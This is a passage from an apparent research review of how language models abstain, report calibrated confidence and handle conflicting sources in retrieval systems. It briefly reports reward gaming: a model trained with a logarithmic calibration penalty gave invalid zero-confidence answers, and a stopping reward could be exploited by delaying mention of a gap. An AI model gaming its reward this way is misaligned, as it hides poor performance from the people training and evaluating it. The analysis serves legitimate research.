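In their main language experiment, Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, on mathematics problems with five values of $c$. They paired each value with a matching instruction, ranging from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

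Assuming the boldest setting attempted every problem, it solved 20.9% of them, while the cautious setting solved 17.8%, got 8.9% wrong and declined 73.3%. The cautious setting's answers would then be right two-thirds of the time, compared with about a fifth for the boldest setting. A user would get far fewer answers from the cautious setting, but nearly all the missing ones would have been wrong.

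The researchers then gave the same model questions from AbstentionBench, most of which are not about mathematics. Its F1 score for abstaining rose from 0.472 at $c = 0.2$ to 0.677 at $c = 0.8$. A similar model with ordinary instruction training scored 0.590. So some caution learned on hard mathematics carried over to questions with missing facts or false premises.

The result is less impressive than it looks because 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable. A model that abstained on every question would get an F1 score of about 0.62 on the pooled questions, though this comparison is rough because the published scores are averages across 20 datasets. The trained model also gives the same "I don't know" whether a problem is too hard for it, a fact is missing or experts disagree. A dog owner who asks about a prednisone dose needs to be told that the dog's weight is missing, but the reward gives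 no extra credit for saying so.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model could instead always answer and state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

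where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer given with full confidence earns 1 point, and a wrong one given with full confidence loses 1. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward works out to

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence $q$ equals its true chance of being right, $p$. A model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.36 points if it says 60% and 0.20 if it says 100%. The highest expected reward is $p^2$, so the model also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

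A logarithmic penalty would also reward honest confidence, but it has no upper limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model can then avoid the penalty by giving an answer it expects to be wrong and stating almost no confidence in it. In a small test by Damani and colleagues, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer with zero confidence on nearly every task, so its calibration was near-perfect but its accuracy was 0%. With the squared penalty, the model answered 34.4% of the tasks correctly and its confidence stayed accurate.

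The squared penalty can still reduce accuracy somewhat. When Arora and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model with RLCR, its confidence kept improving, but its accuracy on AIME peaked about 400 steps into training and then declined. In their tests, GracefulRL also achieved more successes with fewer errors than RLCR models that abstained whenever their confidence was below a threshold. Arora and colleagues designed GracefulRL themselves, and this comparison covers only mathematics.

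When sources conflict, a single confidence score doesn't show why a model is uncertain. Suppose a woman asks how much vitamin D her 80-year-old parent should take, and the model correctly puts 30% confidence in one dose. She can't tell from that number whether the model failed to find the right page or experts have never established a best dose.

### Rewarding a model for stopping

Reasoning models often mention a missing fact and then carry on to an answer. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that when a question lacked information, models needed no more than about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify the gap. Their method, SURE, penalizes what comes after that point:

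$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,a - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the model correctly answers or abstains, $n$ is the number of sentences in its reasoning, and $k$ is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. Another language model identifies that sentence.

Suppose a model notices the gap in sentence 10. It earns about 0.92 points if it correctly abstains after sentence 12, but only 0.63 if it continues to sentence 40 before abstaining. If it guesses after sentence 40 instead, it earns 0.13.

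A model could exploit this formula by mentioning the gap later instead of stopping sooner. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the first mention of the gap stayed in about the same place or moved earlier. On average across four small models, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by 15 to 18 percentage points (the paper gives two averages).

| Reward | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
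|---|---|
| Correct answers and abstentions only | −0.02 |
| The same, with a penalty for length | −0.09 |
| SURE | −0.03 |

All three rewards improved abstention, including the one that ignored length. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and every reward gave credit for declining them, which may account for much of the gain. SURE mainly improves on the plain reward by saving computation, and it improves on a simple length penalty by still letting the model reason at length when a question needs it. The test questions came from the same two collections as the training questions, so this experiment provides less evidence about transfer than the one with GracefulRL.

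### Training on conflicting sources

None of these methods deals directly with sources that disagree. Some researchers train models on such conflicts, but usually with one expected answer per question. *ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes three earlier methods. KCR rewards a model for following one coherent side of a conflict between documents. Trustworthy-Alignment trains a model to follow a document that contradicts its memory, even though the researchers have altered the document. Knowledgeable-R1 trains a model to decide when to rely on memory instead. Trustworthy-Alignment may make a model easier to mislead with a false page, and none of the three methods suits every mix of good and bad documents.

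Training on one kind of conflict can also undo progress on another. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores, out of 100, for how closely its answers matched the expected ones.

| Training | Documents disagree | Document contradicts memory |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds mixed, standard method | 78.4 | 74.2 |
| First document conflicts, then memory conflicts | 70.8 | 77.3 |
| First memory conflicts, then document conflicts | 79.7 | 69.2 |
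| KCR | 82.2 | 74.6 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 74.8 | 78.2 |
| ReCon | 82.0 | 83.0 |

In both training orders, the model got worse at whichever kind of conflict it had practised first. ReCon mixes the two kinds and tracks how much each contributes to the model's learning. When one kind falls behind, the model gets extra practice on questions of that kind it has failed. The practice starts partway through a failed attempt, at a point where the model's uncertainty suddenly rose.

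ReCon gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the expected one and 0 otherwise. This suits a question about a release date that one web page has wrong. But if sources disagree about whether a healthy adult in Prague should have a vitamin D test, someone would still have to enter "yes" or "no" as the expected answer, and a reply that accurately reported both positions would score 0.

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained models on 862 examples of a three-stage process. The model first decides whether each document supports an answer, partly supports one or is irrelevant. It then identifies which of the five relations between sources that Cattan and colleagues defined applies, such as outdated information or conflicting opinions. Finally, it writes an answer suited to that relation, or refuses if the documents are insufficient.

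Training most improved the models' ability to refuse when the evidence was insufficient. On 736 new questions, the F1 score for refusing was at most 0.429 for the four untrained models and at least 0.826 after training. The trained models did about as well with a 40-word prompt as with one of nearly 2,000 words, so they no longer needed detailed instructions. But the refusal examples for training and testing came from the same earlier dataset, so the models may do worse on other kinds of insufficient evidence.

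Training did not consistently help the models find the right answer when there was one. Their handling of disagreement mostly improved, but by less. With the long prompt, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's replies that suited the type of conflict rose from 72.1% to 80.5%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 81.1% to 78.0%. Telling trained models the correct type of conflict raised this share by only 1.3 points on average.

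### What could reward a report of disagreement?

Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of the expected answers to questions like the one about vitamin D tests follow the Endocrine Society and 40% follow the Central European experts. If a model gets one point for matching the expected answer and none otherwise, always siding with the Society averages 0.6 points. Siding with the Society 60% of the time and the Central European experts 40% of the time averages $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, and reporting both views scores zero. This reward therefore trains the model to give only one side's answer when experts disagree.

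*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in small models trained on a puzzle game. A key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the chance that the lock has changed is 57%, and the models chose the hammer 56% of the time. After reinforcement learning, they chose it 77% of the time, because training rewarded winning, not matching the odds.

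A better reward would need two kinds of practice question. Where one source is simply wrong, the model would earn a point for giving the right answer. Where experts disagree, it would earn a point for reporting the positions fairly. The wrong kind of reply would earn nothing in either case. Let $d$ be the probability that a disagreement is genuine, and $a$ the probability that the model would pick the right answer if it is not. Reporting both positions is then the better choice when

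$$d > (1-d)\,a$$

If $a$ is 0.8, the model should report a disagreement when it is more than 44% sure that the disagreement is genuine. The first kind of question is essential because without it, the model could earn full marks by presenting two sides of everything, even a settled fact like the release date of *Prison Break*, and that strategy would be another version of always abstaining.

This scheme is only a sketch, and the hard part is deciding automatically whether a report is fair. Mishra and colleagues used three language models to rate whether replies suited the type of conflict. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models agreed with people at 0.41, while people agreed with one another at 0.67. A model trained on such ratings would learn the mistakes in them too.

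It would be safer to reward things that a program can compare with an answer key, as Mishra and colleagues plan to do with document judgments and conflict types. For the vitamin D question, the key could list both positions and who holds each. A reply would earn credit for including both and attributing them correctly, and lose it for inventing a third. The key would not show the strength of the evidence on each side, so experts would still need to check a sample of replies.

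Rewards alone may also be too slow if models rarely report disagreements. In the puzzle game, a training run had a 50% chance of learning a rare move only if about 35 groups of attempts were likely to include a win that used that move. The number is probably different for chatbots, but there too a reward can't reinforce a reply the model never writes. Showing the model some good examples first, as Mishra and colleagues did, gives later rewards something to reinforce.

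### Who decides which source is right?

Every answer key for conflicting sources requires a decision about which source to trust. Researchers often avoid this decision by inventing the conflict, so they know which passage is false. When Schuster and colleagues trained against repetition, they used the original model's preferences as the standard. Mishra and colleagues labeled each document's quality based on its web address, but they caution that the labels do not rank publishers by credibility.

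In some fields, an established authority determines which source prevails. The law determines which court can overrule another, so lawyers can write an answer key and other lawyers can check it. A company can decide whether an email from its finance department overrides the staff handbook. No such authority ranks the Endocrine Society against the Central European experts, so the correct answer is that they disagree. Doctors who know both guidelines should write that answer, because ordinary raters may prefer the more confident reply.

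A developer can also train a model to follow a stated ranking of sources instead of memorizing one. Kalai and colleagues propose something similar for caution. They suggest stating in the question how serious an error would be, because that depends on the situation. GracefulRL already trains one model to follow five levels of caution. In the same way, a developer could pair one set of documents with different rankings and reward the model for following whichever ranking is in the instructions. A law firm and a hospital could then use the same model with different rankings.

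A public chatbot would need a default ranking of sources, because few users will supply one. The company running the chatbot would choose this default, and outsiders could challenge it only if the company published it. A default written in the model's instructions is easier to correct than one learned in training. For example, the Endocrine Society replaced its 2011 vitamin D guideline in 2024. A model trained to prefer the 2011 version would have needed retraining, while a model trained to follow stated rankings would have needed one new line of instructions.

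## What can system design change?

A developer can also leave the model as it is and change the steps around it. The standard pipeline combines the retrieved passages into one prompt, so the model has to detect any disagreement, assess it and write the answer in a single call. A pipeline designed for disagreement has a separate step for each of these tasks. The table shows how such a pipeline handles the question "Should a healthy 40-year-old in Prague have their vitamin D level tested?"

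| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Keep source details | Every chunk carries its issuer, date, status and intended patients |
| 2. Filter by applicability | The system sets aside both copies of the 2011 guideline, which covers patients at risk and has been replaced |
| 3. Extract each document's answer | Central European experts (2023): test. Endocrine Society (2024): no routine test |
| 4. Classify the conflict | Experts disagree |
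| 5. Combine the evidence | Neither side clearly outweighs the other |
| 6. Choose a response | Report both positions |
| 7. Write | The reply names each body and gives its advice |
| 8. Check each claim | The system compares every sentence with the document behind it |

The research systems that handle conflicts each cover only some of these steps, mostly the middle ones.

### Which sources apply to the user?

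Publishers' labels for date, place and status help only if the system copies them onto every chunk and then uses them. A filter can also do harm, because later steps can't use what it removes. If it drops the 2011 guideline for everyone, a patient who has had a gastric bypass won't get advice that may still suit them.

The filter therefore needs three verdicts: the source applies, it doesn't apply, or whether it applies depends on a fact the user hasn't given. In the appeal example, the 30-day rule and the 60-day rule both get the third verdict until the user says who the other party was, so the system should ask for that fact.

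ConflictRAG, the system from Wang and colleagues' vitamin D example, has no such filter. It scores documents on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with one another. None of these criteria directly measures whether a source covers the user's case.

### One model instance for each document

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces MADAM-RAG, a system that gives each document to a separate instance of a language model, called an agent, which answers from that document alone. Another instance, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a summary. The agents read the summary and may revise their answers, for up to three rounds.

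Suppose a user asks when Michael Jordan was born. One agent has a page on the basketball player (1963), another has a page on the computer scientist (1956), and a third has a page that somebody altered to read 1998. The aggregator should keep the first two answers and reject the third.

The developers compared this with putting all the documents into one prompt. A reply counted as correct only if it included every right answer and no wrong one.

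| Test | Llama 3.3 70B: one prompt | MADAM-RAG | GPT-4o-mini: one prompt | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithEval (one right answer, some altered passages) | 27.3% | 43.1% | 21.0% | 38.5% |
| AmbigDocs (several right answers) | 54.2% | 58.2% | 51.5% | 63.0% |
| RAMDocs (several right answers, altered passages and irrelevant pages) | 32.6% | 34.4% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

The gain is large on FaithEval but only two or three points on RAMDocs, which is the closest of the three to a real search. According to the paper, the aggregator improved results on FaithEval by 19% and the extra rounds of debate by 5.3%, so most of the benefit came from comparing the answers.

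The method can do much worse than ordinary RAG on easy questions. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) rebuilt MADAM-RAG with GPT-5-mini and tested it on 921 questions for which the search had found a page with the answer. With no false documents added, ordinary RAG answered 92.0% correctly, while the rebuilt MADAM-RAG answered 56.6% correctly and gave no definite answer to 41.4%. One possible reason is that many of the ten agents had pages without the answer, and the aggregator treated their replies as grounds for doubt.

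Ten agents and an aggregator make 33 model calls per question over three rounds. The median question took 336.9 seconds, compared with 6.4 seconds for ordinary RAG. Korn ran the agents one after another, so running them in parallel would reduce the delay but not the number of calls. Korn also used different models from the original developers and had the agents read one another's full replies instead of the aggregator's summary. Because of these differences, the 56.6% may understate what the method can do.

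Other evidence also suggests that debate adds little. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 opinion questions. Telling them to be friendly or hostile greatly changed how often they said they agreed, but in more than 90% of comparisons, a model ended with the option it first chose. These questions had no right answer, so the study doesn't show whether debate improves accuracy. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that one agent does better than several on questions that require combining several facts, when both are allowed the same amount of thinking.

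Reading the documents separately is probably the part worth keeping. In the earlier test on people who share a name, Qwen1.5 72B did far better when given one passage at a time than when given all of them together. A system can read five passages separately and compare the answers once, without debate.

### Finding and classifying the conflict

ConflictRAG compares its documents in pairs. Five documents make ten pairs, and asking a language model about each pair is slow and expensive, so a small classifier judges every pair first. A language model then checks only the pairs on which the classifier is less than 70% confident.

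| Method | Accuracy | Time | Cost per 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model for every pair | 95.1% | 2,340 ms | $34.00 |
| Small classifier only | 89.2% | 120 ms | $0 |
| Classifier, then language model if unsure | 90.8% | 845 ms | $12.80 |

The combined method saves 62% of the cost, but it makes almost twice as many mistakes as the language model alone (9.2% of pairs, compared with 4.9%). It never sends the language model the pairs on which the classifier is confident but wrong.

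The system then treats each type of conflict differently. For a factual conflict, it picks the most credible source. For a conflict between sources from different dates, it favours the latest and mentions the change. For a conflict of opinion, it presents each view and who holds it. The rule for dates would fail in *Morton v. Mancari*, where the older statute prevailed because it was more specific.

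The next table compares ConflictRAG with ordinary RAG and with a single detailed prompt to find, classify and resolve any conflicts. All three used GPT-4o-mini.

| Correct answers | ConflictQA | NQ-Conflict | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 49.2% | 53.4% | 46.8% |
| One detailed prompt | 63.1% | 65.3% | 60.5% |
| ConflictRAG | 68.9% | 71.4% | 65.8% |

The single prompt achieved 66% to 72% of the improvement, depending on the test. ConflictRAG's lead over it shrinks to 3.1–3.7 points after correcting for the grader's possible preference for structured replies.

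On NQ-Conflict, removing detection lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 54.8%, removing resolution lowered it to 58.2%, and removing classification lowered it to 63.5%. All three are worse than the single prompt. Removing the notes that tell the reader about a conflict lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, but the transparency rating fell from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5. A developer who looked only at accuracy might well cut those notes.

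Classification is also the weakest step. ConflictRAG chose the right conflict type for 74.3% of pairs on NQ-Conflict, where GPT-4o had inserted the conflicts, and for 65.7% on AmbigQA, where they occur naturally. If the system mistakes a disagreement between experts for a factual error, it picks one side and the reader never learns that the experts disagree.

### Combining evidence without hiding the conflict

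A system that has to weigh several answers needs a way to represent doubt. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, use Dempster–Shafer theory, a relative of probability theory in which a source can leave part of its support open instead of dividing it among the answers. A small model reads each passage and gives every candidate answer an evidence score. With $M$ candidates and scores $e_1, \dots, e_M$, the support for answer $j$ and the open share are

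$$b_j = \frac{e_j}{M + \sum_k e_k}, \qquad u = \frac{M}{M + \sum_k e_k}$$

Suppose there are two candidates, A and B. A source that scores 8 for A and 0 for B puts 8/10, or 0.8, on A and leaves 0.2 open. A second source that scores 0 for A and 3 for B puts 3/5, or 0.6, on B and leaves 0.4 open. An irrelevant page scores 0 for both and leaves the full 1.0 open.

To combine the two sources, the system multiplies their shares.

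| | Source two: B (0.6) | Source two: open (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| **Source one: A (0.8)** | Conflict: 0.48 | A: 0.32 |
| **Source one: open (0.2)** | B: 0.12 | Open: 0.08 |

The rules for combining evidence differ in what they do with the 0.48. Dempster's rule, the classic one, discards it and divides the other shares by 0.52 so that they add up to 1. Yager's rule adds the whole conflict to the open share. Hossain and colleagues use a compromise, in which a fraction $\lambda$ of the conflict becomes open and the answers divide the rest in their existing proportions. Their default is $\lambda = 0.6$, which makes the open share

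$$0.08 + 0.6 \times 0.48 \approx 0.37$$

The system answers directly if the open share is below 0.35, reports the disagreement from 0.35 up to 0.65, and abstains at 0.65 or more. The last column below covers the ambiguous questions in CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions with web pages, and gives the share of replies with at least one unsupported claim.

| Rule | A | B | Open | Reply in the example | Unsupported replies on CRAG |
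|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.15 | "A" | 45.6% |
| $\lambda = 0$ | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.08 | "A" | 42.1% |
| $\lambda = 0.6$ (default) | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.37 | Reports the disagreement | 34.8% |
| Yager ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.56 | Reports the disagreement | 35.2% |

Keeping the conflict was clearly helpful, but the difference between the last two rows is too small to matter. The rate was 68.4% for ordinary RAG and 45.3% for Corrective RAG, which checks its search results and tries to fix poor ones. EvidentialRAG properly reported the disagreement in only 51.2% of the conflicting cases. It took 2.1 seconds per question, compared with 1.2 for ordinary RAG and 3.5 for Corrective RAG. On CRAG's standard questions, it was about as accurate as Corrective RAG.

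Removing the step that chooses a response raised the rate of unsupported replies from 34.8% to 54.1%, while replacing the fusion rule raised it to 47.2%. Measuring a conflict is of little use if the model must still give a definite answer.

Some of the published results are hard to explain. With $\lambda = 0$, a conflict between two sources always leaves less uncertainty than it does under Dempster's rule. The system should therefore answer directly more often and make more mistakes, but it made fewer mistakes. Raising both thresholds should have the same effect, yet the rate of unsupported replies fell from 38.2% to 32.1%. The exact settings therefore deserve less trust than the general finding.

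The open share can also be the same in two situations that call for different replies. If two sources each put 0.95 on opposite answers, the open share at the default setting is 0.54. It is also 0.54 if one weak page puts 0.46 on A and the other page is irrelevant. The system would report a disagreement in both cases, although the sources conflict only in the first. Under Yager's rule, the two strong sources would instead leave 0.91 open, and the system would abstain when the reader needs to hear both sides. Hossain and colleagues already calculate the amount of conflict (0.90 in the first case and 0 in the second) but don't use it to choose the reply. Using it together with the open share would let the system distinguish disagreement from a lack of evidence.

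Copies also distort the result, because the fusion treats every page as new evidence. In the original example, adding an exact copy of source one after source two lowers the open share from 0.37 to 0.16, and the system replies with a plain "A". If the system adds the copy before source two, the open share is 0.36 and the reply still reports the disagreement. The system should therefore remove copies before fusing the pages, and developers should test whether page order changes the reply.

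### When documents contradict the model's memory

ConflictRAG has the model answer once from memory and once from the documents, and it always follows the documents if the answers differ. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases the choice between memory and documents on three signals. Two measure how close the question and the passage are in subject and in factual content, and the third estimates whether the model can answer from memory.

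To get the first two signals, they trained two encoders, which turn text into vectors. The first was trained to place a statement near both its paraphrases and its contradictions, since all of them are about the same thing. The second was trained to place it near its paraphrases only. A high score from the first and a low score from the second suggest that a passage is on topic but in conflict. The signals then guide the model through a soft prompt, a short series of trained vectors placed before the text.

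This method adds only 0.3% to the number of parameters, and the model still generates text at 94% of its normal speed. When each question came with one page from Google, Llama 3 8B answered 54.8% correctly with this method and 51.2% with the best alternative tested. For a 13-billion-parameter model, its lead was only 0.2 percentage points.

Ye and colleagues' results table seems to conflict with one of their main claims, a 29.3-point reduction in cases where misleading text overrides a correct memory. The table labels lower scores on this measure as better, but on one test their method scores 61.9 and plain prompting scores 19.5. In their ablations, they treat a drop in the score as harmful, so the label may be reversed.

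Removing the third signal lowered the two main measures by about 18 and 26 points. When the model's estimate of its own ability to answer was below 0.3, it replaced its remembered answer with the document's about 42% of the time, compared with only 4% when the estimate was above 0.7. This is risky when facts change, because a model confident in the 2011 vitamin D dose would tend to ignore the 2024 page that replaced it. Systems therefore need to consider dates as well as confidence.

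After writing the reply, the system can compare each claim with each document, as ConflictScore does. This check also makes mistakes. Liu and colleagues describe an article that argued both for and against the idea that cats understand human emotions. Their method labelled the article as contradicting the idea, but the human label was "support".

### Do the extra steps remove more errors than they add?

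A mistake in one step carries over into the next. Ye and colleagues analyse this for a system with a conflict detector, whose overall error rate is

$$P(\text{error}) = (1-\rho)\big[(1-\gamma)\varepsilon + \gamma\beta\big] + \rho\big[(1-\alpha)\beta + \alpha\zeta\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of questions for which the search returns misleading text. The detector misses a share $\alpha$ of these and wrongly flags a share $\gamma$ of the others. The model's error rate is $\varepsilon$ on sound text without a flag, $\beta$ after any flag, and $\zeta$ on misleading text that the detector misses.

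The table uses invented values: $\alpha$ is 20%, $\gamma$ is 10%, $\varepsilon$ is 5% and $\beta$ is 15%.

| Searches with misleading text ($\rho$) | Model's error rate on such text without help ($\zeta$) | Overall errors, no detector | Overall errors, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 16.0% | 9.6% |
| 1% | 60% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

In the first row, the detector prevents many errors. In the second, misleading text is so rare that false alarms cause more errors than the detector prevents. In the third, the stronger model handles most misleading text without help, so the detector adds nothing. (A stronger model would probably also make fewer mistakes after a flag, which would restore some of the benefit.) A developer should therefore measure how often conflicts occur in the system's documents before adding a detector.

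Improving one step of a system doesn't always improve its answers. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system that checks for contradictions when someone uploads a document and again when it answers a question. Two methods of ranking passages did equally well on a standard search test, but in the complete system, answer correctness was 11.6 points higher with one than with the other. A method for choosing how many passages to include improved the selection but not the answers.

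In most of these tests, researchers create artificial conflicts by swapping one name or number for another. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes a shortage of benchmarks with different kinds of conflict among several outside sources. Artificial conflicts can be easier to find than real ones. Zahweh and colleagues' upload check caught 78.7% of the contradictions in documents they had altered, but would have caught only 59.5% of those between real Wikipedia passages. Swapped names can also be so implausible that a model ignores them, and the test then understates the harm a believable mistake would do.

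### Who sets the credibility scores?

Any system that picks a winner has to decide how much to trust each source. ConflictRAG asks a language model to score the documents on its five criteria, then gives more weight to the criteria on which the documents differ most. If $p_{ij}$ is document $i$'s share of all the points on criterion $j$, and there are $m$ documents, the weight of the criterion is

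$$w_j = \frac{1-H_j}{\sum_k (1-H_k)}, \qquad H_j = \frac{\sum_i p_{ij}\ln(1/p_{ij})}{\ln m}$$

$H_j$ is 1 when all the documents score the same, so a criterion on which they tie gets no weight.

That is sensible for ties, but a large difference isn't always important. Suppose a medical guideline scores 0.9 for authority and 0.2 for recency, a new blog post scores 0.3 and 0.8, and they tie on everything else. Authority then gets a weight of 0.40 and recency 0.60, so the blog post ranks first. On 200 factual conflicts, the method still chose the same source as people 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% when a language model chose directly and 71.2% when all the criteria had equal weight.

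EvidentialRAG avoids the problem by treating all passages as equally reliable, which Hossain and colleagues list as a limitation. A developer could account for reliability by reducing the support from a weaker source and counting the difference as open. But in the original example, halving the trust in source two lowers the open share from 0.37 to 0.28, and the system answers "A" instead of reporting the disagreement, so whether users learn of a conflict can depend on a setting they never see.

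A system can also estimate reliability from data. According to *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026), RA-RAG estimates one reliability score per source. This is too coarse for a source such as the company registry, whose reliability depends on the question, and it doesn't suit a source that makes the rule.

### Would a stronger model make these steps unnecessary?

The case for simplicity is fairly strong. One good prompt gave GPT-4o-mini most of ConflictRAG's improvement, and ordinary RAG with GPT-5-mini answered 92% of Korn's questions correctly. The experiments on ConflictRAG, MADAM-RAG and EvidentialRAG used models from 2024 and 2025 that are now well behind the best, so they don't show how much the same steps would add to a model from late 2026.

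A stronger model helps most with extracting answers, recognizing the type of conflict and writing a fair summary, because these steps depend on reading and reasoning. A developer with a strong model could reasonably start with one detailed prompt and add a separate step only where the model repeatedly makes mistakes in tests. To limit delay and computation, the system could run the slower steps only when a quick check finds a possible conflict or when a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

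Other steps supply information that the model doesn't have. Even a strong model can't tell from an undated chunk that the publisher has withdrawn the document, though it may search for a newer version. It also can't know whether the user has had a gastric bypass. And better reasoning won't help it determine whether an email from the finance department can change the staff handbook if the company never decided that.

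### When should a person decide?

In the handbook case, someone with the power to settle the rule should do so once, before employees start asking. Zahweh and colleagues' upload check works this way. When a new passage seems to contradict one from another file, the system holds it back and shows a reviewer both texts. The reviewer can keep either one, keep both with a note that they conflict, or write a replacement.

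In their test, this reduced how often the model received the false text from 85% to 18% of affected questions. The share of answers containing the false detail fell from 3.5% to 0.5%. Accuracy rose by 2.5 or 5.5 points, depending on how the system ranked passages, but neither increase was statistically significant. The reviewer was a program that always resolved real conflicts correctly, so a human reviewer would probably achieve less.

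Warnings given when the model answered were less dependable. They appeared for 80.6% of the affected questions where the model had received both versions, but also for 14.5% of the questions where nothing it received conflicted. They required an average of 9.7 extra model calls per question. Checking once at upload also means that later users don't each have to judge the same warning.

Reviews take time, though. The upload check produced 173 decisions for 860 chunks, and only 7 of those decisions were false alarms. Zahweh and colleagues had filled these documents with contradictions, so an ordinary collection should need fewer decisions per chunk. They also found no way to adjust the workload, because in two of their tests the detector's confidence was at least 0.85 for every conflict it reported, whether or not the conflict was real.

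Some conflicts can be referred to a person only after a user asks the question. If the system can't establish which appeal deadline applies and the user may lose the right to appeal, the system should refer the user to the court's clerk or a lawyer and say that the deadline depends on whether a federal agency was a party. A patient who gets conflicting advice on a vitamin D test can take both positions to a doctor, and the choice may depend partly on what the patient wants. Other conflicts, such as one about when the Titanic sailed, need no referral.

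A reviewer can also make things worse. Someone working quickly through a long list might always keep the newer document, and the system would remove an older rule that still applies. Zahweh and colleagues' system records every decision in a log, so someone else can at least restore the rule and find out who removed it.
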